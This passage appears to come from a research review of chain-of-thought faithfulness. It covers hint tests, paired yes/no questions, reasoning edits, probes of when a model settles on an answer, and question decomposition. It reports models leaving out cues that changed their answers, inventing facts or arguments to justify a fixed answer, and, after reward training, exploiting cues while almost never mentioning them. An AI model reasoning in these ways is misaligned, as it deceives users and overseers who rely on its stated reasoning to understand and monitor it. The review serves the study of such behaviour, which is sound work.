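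Reasoning may be riskier when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models behave in that situation, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. However, GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, so longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause. Differences in training may explain the gap instead.

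### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

All this assumes that models store many facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests that assumption on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counts as storing a fact if it can usually supply the missing part when given the original passage up to that point. It counts as knowing the fact only if it usually answers four questions correctly. Two ask in the same direction as the passage, and two ask in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

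Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts that failed the storage test. This difference is consistent with reasoning helping a model find stored facts. Deduction from other facts could also explain it, since a model that lacks one fact may lack related ones too, but these questions need little deduction.

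Reasoning improved recall most for facts that the models recalled poorly without it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was 20.1 points for stored facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for those from the most-visited. For GPT-5, it was 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce. This may help explain why Sprague and colleagues found so little benefit from reasoning on factual multiple-choice questions, since that format removes much of the recall problem.

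In the models trained to reason, reasoning raised the share of correct answers among repeated tries at the same question, so it did not help only by making the answers more varied. More variety would give a model more chances to be right, but would not by itself raise that share.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that many recall failures occur at the first token of the answer. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For Curie's birthplace, this would be like supplying "War" and letting the model add "saw". On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy.

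A correct first token also rules out most other answers, so the models might only have been guessing from a shorter list. To check this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same answer type and had equal probability under the model. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, which suggests that they recognised them. Reasoning could also correct most of the errors that the first token corrected. So reasoning seems to help a model find the start of an answer that it can then complete.

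In *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts, reasoning helped more with simple lists than with complex ones that required several details about each item. This suggests that reasoning helps models recall and organise what they know, but helps less when there is more to retrieve.

### Asking for reasoning and training for recall

Ma and Hewitt separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of asking for it. They suppressed the reasoning of three open models by inserting an empty reasoning section, then let them reason as usual, then added "think step-by-step" to the prompt. They ran only the last two tests on GPT-5.2.

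| Accuracy on TriviaQA | Reasoning suppressed | Usual reasoning | "Think step-by-step" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | | 90.8% | 91.5% |

The first column may understate how well GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo answer without reasoning, because an empty reasoning section may be unlike anything in their training. Gekhman and colleagues tested models designed to run with or without reasoning, which makes their comparison fairer.

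The added phrase raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average across TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but it lowered the three open models' accuracy on mathematics. Ma and Hewitt conclude from this contrast that models do not, by default, reason about facts as well as they could. However, the phrase also raised GPT-5.2's mathematics score, from 90.4% to 91.6%, so the contrast does not hold for the strongest model they tested.

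Training had a larger effect. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They rewarded right answers and correct formatting, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose by 27.1 points under exact match but by 9.9 points under more lenient scoring, so much of the apparent gain came from the form of the answers. The lenient score also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on.

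The reasoning did not become visibly better. Its average length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just stated the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right reasoning is whatever gets the model to recall the fact, even if it makes little sense to a reader.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights to give short answers without written reasoning. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set so that the models could not simply learn the test answers. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, it rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 13 to 14 points for the other two models. The training raised accuracy more than chain of thought or taking the most common of 32 answers did for the untrained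 models.

Training may also have taught the models to be as specific as the reference answers, for example by naming a city instead of a country. That would improve the answer type without improving recall. But the gains mostly carried over to question sets the models had not trained on, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The trained models needed only one or two tries to reach the accuracy that the originals reached in 16 or 32. By 256 tries, the originals had nearly caught up, so training had mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. Some answers had been very hard to reach before training, but the trained models gave the right answer as their first choice for 6–13% of the questions that the originals had failed in all 128 tries.

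Yang and colleagues agree with Gekhman and colleagues, Ma and Hewitt, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models store facts they often fail to give, and that accuracy can improve without the model learning new ones. But the gain from training shrank with more tries, whereas the gain from reasoning often grew. Reasoning may help models find answers that repeated direct attempts miss, while training makes answers they could already reach more likely to come first. The studies used different models and questions, so a direct comparison would require testing both methods on the same model.

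Training for recall also has limits. On SimpleQA, a set of especially hard questions, the models in *Beyond Reasoning* started at 4–5% accuracy and did not improve consistently. When a model almost never answers correctly, reinforcement learning has very few correct answers to reward.

### Better answers from uninformative reasoning

These results matter for faithfulness because part of the accuracy gain does not depend on the content of the reasoning. If repeating "Let me think." can help a model recall a fact, a paragraph of sensible reasoning may also help by giving the model more computation before it answers. A reader who took that reasoning as the grounds for the answer would then be mistaken.

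Factual priming depends on the content of the facts a model writes, but it doesn't make those facts reasons for the answer. For example, a model might write that Curie's father taught in Warsaw and then recall that she was born there. The first fact could have cued the second without proving it.

The prompt "First state the facts you rely on, then name the city" may therefore improve recall, although none of these studies tested that wording.

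## Do models mention what moved their answers?

Models often leave out what changed their answers. When researchers add a cue that changes an answer, models have acknowledged it in their stated reasoning in anywhere from almost none to about 90% of cases, depending on the model, the cue and the judge that reads the reasoning. Models also sometimes distort facts or arguments to fit an answer without an added cue, though the best models did so on fewer than 1% of the question pairs in the largest test.

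### The hint test

The *hint test* has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the cued option.
4. Count how often the stated reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Suppose a model is asked to choose Curie's birthplace from four cities. It answers "Warsaw", but it answers "Kraków" when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Kraków. If its reasoning for "Kraków" describes Curie's supposed childhood there and never mentions the professor, the reasoning omits something that changed the answer.

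Some switches happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. As an invented example, suppose that on 100 questions with four options, a model switches to the cued option 30 times and to one of the other two options 10 times. Its reasoning mentions the cue in 10 of the 30 cases, or 33%. If chance switches spread evenly over the options, each of the other two received about 5, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the cued option were probably chance as well. With n options, and assuming that chance switches never come with a mention of the cue,

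corrected rate = mentions / (switches to the cued option − switches to other options / (n − 2))

which gives 10 / (30 − 10/2), or 40%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These cues systematically changed models' answers to a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention the cues in their stated reasoning.

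In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason before answering. They used six kinds of cue: a suggested answer, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Young reports that when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

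Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Models mentioned the cues modestly more often at first, but the rates then levelled off. When the training instead taught models to exploit cues for reward, they mentioned the cues in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Rates by cue and by judge

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions from MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions. The cue always pointed to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which a text cue had changed the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this range. Two models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

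| Cue | Changed answers | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer expected by the grading software | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged social pressure less often than cues that involved breaking rules. But these figures depend heavily on how the responses were judged. When Young used a keyword search, with a panel of three models for the unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any reference to the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The models therefore seem to have mentioned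 the professor nearly every time, but often without giving the opinion as a reason for their answer.

Models mentioned the cue far more often in their reasoning than in their final replies, so someone who sees only the reply will usually miss it. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of cases and the reply in 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but the prompt only told them to select an answer, so the replies may simply have been brief.

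### Newer models

The hint test works only if models follow the cues. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) reports that all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some cues. It disputes the claim in some of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, that newer Claude models hardly did so any more. An automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiments, mostly to a human's design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored users' wrong suggestions, but followed a black square beside a wrong option on 24% of the eligible questions.

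All thirty models acknowledged the cue more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from the correction for chance. A model receives a correct cue only on questions it first got wrong, and it may find the right answer by itself on a second try. These switches aren't spread evenly over the options, so the correction misses them and the test counts them as unfaithful. Excluding questions that a model ever answered correctly without a cue reduced the gap to 19 points.

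The remaining gap might arise because a correct answer is easier to justify without citing the cue. Young describes a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds generally, Young's rates overstate how often models mention correct cues, because all his cues were wrong.

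It is hard to say whether models have become more faithful since 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Chen and colleagues' 39%, but he used more explicit cues and a different judge. The Redwood replication failed to reproduce the 39% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, but came close when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same reasoning. Much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent improvement may therefore come from the change of judge.

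In the replication, GPT-5 acknowledged cues fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed wrong cues more often than most models did. OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, and these may have left out some mentions of the cues.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Anthropic's audits kept finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind did not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports. Because each company uses its own tests, the results don't show which models are more faithful.

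### Yes to both questions

Planted cues are artificial, so tests that use them don't show whether models produce unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of factual questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", asked separately. One answer should be yes and the other no. If a model answers yes to both and gives a sensible-looking argument each time, at least one argument is wrong, and something other than the stated facts may have decided the answer.

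They built 4,834 pairs of questions about 29 properties, such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the latitude of towns. Most of the subjects were fairly obscure. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before saying yes or no. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
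- Across all questions with the same property and comparison, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, although the right answers were evenly split.
- The question that it got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against this lean.

The lean towards yes or no takes the place of the planted cue, and the stated reasoning never mentions it.

The clearest example involves two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes in 25 of 25 tries when asked whether *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* did. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for the first question and after 1999 for the second. The model apparently had no reliable date for *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked directly for the date, it gave years from 1987 to 2013 with reasoning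 on, and with reasoning off it replied that it had no specific information. About a third of its reasoning texts in the comparison contained some doubt about the dates, but none of its final replies did.

In other pairs, the argument changed instead of the facts. When Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the positions of two Californian postcodes, it sometimes wrote that the numbers rise from west to east. When the postcodes were in the opposite order, it sometimes wrote that the numbers rise from east to west, and so reached the same answer.

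| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before chat training | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
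| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning mode | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are too small to rank the models with confidence. A human check suggested that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering, which is more than the share of unfaithful pairs for nine of the sixteen entries, although an ambiguous pair would not necessarily meet the three conditions. For eight entries with some of the lowest rates, Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten times as many answers to the flagged questions, and on average about three quarters of the pairs still met the conditions.

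The prompt probably contributed to the problem by saying that each question had a clear yes or no answer, which pushed a model that didn't know a film's date to answer yes or no anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25% when its reasoning limit was raised. It declined to give a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions with the shorter limit, compared with 6.5% with the longer one. On some questions, the model reasoned for longer and then invented grounds for yes or no.

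Arcuschin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt that allowed "N/A", which removed only part of the problem. The rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.49% to 0.06% for ChatGPT-4o. It barely fell for GPT-4o-mini and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning mode, from 1.84% to 2.01%.

Another possible explanation is that changing the order of the names changes which facts the model recalls. The stated reasoning would then match how the model reached its answer, even when the answer was wrong. This can't explain the pairs in which the model cited the same facts and only its argument changed, which were 18% of unfaithful pairs in the median model. But it could explain the pairs in which only the facts changed, a median of 52%. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the errors consistently favoured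 one answer, which suggests that the model selected facts to fit it. In Llama 3.3 70B, they could also predict about two thirds of the variation in the lean towards yes or no from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. That figure comes from the best of many layers and positions, and they did not test whether changing this state would change the answers. They do not claim to have established whether the answer or the facts came first.

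The method also misses some unfaithful reasoning. When a model answers both questions correctly, its explanations pass even if they played no part in producing its answers.

### Benchmarks without planted cues

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts read more than 1,000 reasoning texts by four models and label each as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, selective explanations and justifications added after the answer.

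| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the right answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and nearly half of the wrong answers came with faithful reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning was more common on the two question sets that depend most on knowledge, which cover common misconceptions and biology. However, the experts could see only the text, so the labels may partly measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned of human ratings. For example, a skipped step may only mean that the model wrote briefly.

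Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this by testing whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do next. A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

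score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Models' own explanations improved the predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain information that an outside observer lacks.

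But 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

These results are more encouraging than the hint test's, but they measure something slightly different. An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without describing the steps that produced it. Most of the tasks also involved judging profiles of people rather than recalling facts.

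### Omitting a cue or hiding a step

A model can leave out a cue without hiding a step that the answer required. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a model can use a cue such as "the answer is A" without any written working, so the cue need not appear in the text. METR compared such cues with harder ones, including one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the models had failed in all ten tries, so a right answer almost certainly came from the cue rather than a lucky guess.

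METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model needed written working to use the clue. Only three plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. This is strong evidence that the models' reasoning rarely left out working they needed to write down, but it depends on a lenient definition, under which a response would pass if it did the clue's arithmetic but attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, as the hint test does, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

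METR's finding offers little reassurance about simple factual questions, because a model can recall Curie's birthplace or follow a professor's suggestion without any written working. It may settle on the suggested city before it writes anything. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin compared two ways of predicting whether a model would use a hint. Predicting from the model's internal state before any reasoning worked as well as having a second model read all of the reasoning.

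Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that doesn't mention the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test. They then sampled many responses to each question and computed pass@k, here the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's suggestion, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the cue was metadata or black squares, sampling more responses made little difference.

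Gemma's high figure shows that the model can mention the cue, but a user normally reads one response, which will usually leave it out. A model that mentions a cue in only 13% of independent responses would also have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses.

They also found that reasoning that never mentioned the cue could still carry part of the cue's effect on the answer, which is a better defence of the reasoning. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to write false details about Curie's childhood in Kraków, and those sentences might then make "Kraków" a more likely answer. The reasoning would leave out the professor's suggestion but still be part of how the model reached its answer.

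When a model doesn't mention a cue that changed its answer, its reasoning has left out a cause of the answer, but the written steps may still have had an effect. Even when the model does mention the cue, the other steps may not be genuine. The hint test also covers only cues that someone thought to plant and answers that switched. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many did not mention the cue. The test discards these cases, although the cue may have made the model less confident without changing its answer.

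Davies and Bearman describe two more kinds of unfaithfulness, which tests with planted cues do not detect. Written text may help a model compute without describing the computation, as the repeated "Let me think." did. The exact wording may also carry information that a reader cannot see. Detecting either kind requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

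## Does the answer depend on the stated steps, and can a prompt make it?

On factual multiple-choice questions, the answer often depends little on the stated steps, because the answer is fixed before the model writes them. On algebra problems and hard science questions, the answer depends on the steps much more. A prompt can increase this dependence by splitting a question into parts that the model answers separately, but the main evidence for this comes from one model tested in 2023.

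### Editing the reasoning

The hint test changes the question and leaves the reasoning to the model. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead kept the question and changed the reasoning, in four ways:

1. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer.
2. They inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and asked for the answer.
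3. They had a model reword the beginning of the reasoning, then let the original model finish it.
4. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

If cutting steps or adding a mistake to them doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on those steps. Rewording the steps tests whether their phrasing carries hidden information, and replacing them with dots tests whether extra computation alone helps.

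The results are dated because they come from an early chat model with 175 billion parameters. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. The table shows six of the sets. The two middle columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
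|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42%, 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 12% | 21% | 68%, 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59%, 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7% | 15% | 82%, 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96%, 96% |

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet edits to the reasoning changed more answers there than on any other set except algebra. Rewording had almost no effect on accuracy. The dots did not improve accuracy, although filler text does help some 2026 models.

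Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-weight model's answers more often than the 175-billion-weight model's. Lanham and colleagues found the same trend on addition problems, where the models had to write the sum instead of picking an option. Reasoning also changed the answer less often for easier sums.

A model that already gets a question right without reasoning is unlikely to change its answer, so this measure partly reflects ability. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises this objection. The trend with size may show only that larger models need less written reasoning on the same questions, not that their reasoning is less faithful on questions hard enough to require it.

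### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which two newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settled on an answer. They took the reasoning up to many different points and predicted the final answer from each in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, predicted it from the model's internal activity.
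- The model itself had to choose an option immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or "N/A" if it pointed to none.

When the probe and the forced choice are right long before the reader is, the model has settled on an answer that its text does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and the forced choice were highly accurate from the start, while the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that often take several steps, all three methods started near chance and mostly improved together. The researchers measured this as the difference between the rates at which the reader's and the probe's accuracy changed. A value near 0 means that the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the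 model's internal state did. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B showed a smaller contrast, scoring 0.435 and 0.227.

One MMLU question was about the meaning of "New World Order." The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

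But the steps after the probe becomes confident can still matter. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The model then identified the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Expressions of doubt also seem to be more than a habit of style, since they appeared in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and in 4.5% of steps otherwise.

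*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer abruptly. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

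They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems, either up to the sentence where it settled or after it.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes up to that sentence | Answer survived changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early steps mattered more, but changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers. Text that adds nothing in its original form can therefore mislead a model once it contains errors.

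Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the question, but Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect. The choice of questions may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

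### Which steps matter and which look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without editing them. They had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point in the text, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

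They called a step consequential if it very probably changed this share by more than 10 points. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this had no effect. Later, in very similar words, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That sentence led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%.

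Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text. The problems were all mathematical, and only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential. The best model without special training did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

Training helped readers identify consequential steps mostly in failed solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained readers rated highest, 55–60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right. Even trained readers mostly can't tell which step made the difference in a correct solution. Failed solutions may be easier to read because the model often produces the wrong answer suddenly at the end.

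Using the same method, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. The cue had usually decided the answer before the reasoning began. A response can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the cue, even if none of its written steps affected the answer.

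### What the tests miss

A model's answer can stay the same after its stated reasoning is edited because the model worked the answer out again. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie's father taught in Warsaw, and a researcher changes "Warsaw" to "Vienna". If the model still answers "Warsaw", it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have used the original sentence but recalled the right city after the edit. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue writing after each inserted mistake, so it could correct the error. Models can also recompute an answer without writing anything. Scalena and colleagues preferred cutting the text to altering it partly for this reason, but cutting doesn't prevent unwritten computation either.

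A step can also affect the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Some models can use repeated filler to do useful computation, so replacing a paragraph with many dots might preserve an answer that depended on the paragraph's length. Zaman and Srivastava therefore replaced the whole text with just three dots. If the answer changes, this test can't show whether the model needed the text's content or only its length.

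Even a step that the answer logically requires can score zero on Du and colleagues' measure. Their example is a model evaluating a logical expression that it can reliably solve. The model has to work out each part correctly, but it would nearly always do so, so writing down one part doesn't make the right answer more likely. The measure therefore shows where the outcome was still uncertain, but it can miss steps that the answer depends on.

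Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that faithful reasoning should have. With P for the prompt, C for the written reasoning and A for the answer, they are:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the reasoning is known.
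- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Cutting parts of the stated reasoning or inserting mistakes into it tests only whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer, not whether it is sufficient or complete. A paragraph ending in "so she was born in Warsaw" is sufficient for that answer even if the model never used the paragraph. Reasoning that leaves out a professor's suggestion is incomplete if the suggestion affected the answer directly.

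Tests of these properties can rank models differently. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. But when Jia and colleagues blocked the answer's access to the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than the DeepSeek model's. A test of necessity would therefore have ranked the two models in the opposite order from the hint test. Jia and colleagues treat the hint test as the standard and conclude that the blocking measure is unreliable. Qwen3-8B may instead have reported the hint more often but depended less on its written reasoning.

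### Splitting the question

A user who can't inspect or retrain a model can still change how it receives the question. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a method called *factored decomposition*:

1. The model breaks the question into sub-questions.
2. It answers each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.
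3. It puts these answers into any later sub-questions that need them, and repeats step 2.
4. It receives the original question again with all the sub-questions and their answers, and gives its final answer.

The model split "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" into separate questions about when each band was formed, received 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

The researchers compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single context. They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

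| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cuts (higher means more dependence) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Effect of misleading cues on accuracy, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, so using separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought. But it roughly doubled the answers' sensitivity to cuts in the reasoning and more than tripled their sensitivity to mistakes in it.

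Isolation should help because it hides the answer the model might be trying to justify. In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes every sentence with the question, the options and any suggested answer in view, so it can select or invent facts to fit. If the model sees only "When was the band The Shins formed?", it has no reason to prefer an early or a late date. Sub-answers also feed directly into later questions, which makes them harder for the model to ignore.

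The results support this explanation. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with sub-questions in one context and 9.2 with sub-questions in separate contexts. Writing sub-questions did not protect accuracy when the suggestion was in the same context. Separate contexts did not remove the effect entirely, probably because the original question was still in the context when the model chose the sub-questions and when it gave the final answer.

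Greater dependence also means that one wrong sub-answer can spoil the final answer. And the method can't do much for "Where was Marie Curie born?", because that is already the kind of question the model would answer in isolation. It can show how a model combines several facts, but not how it recalls each one.

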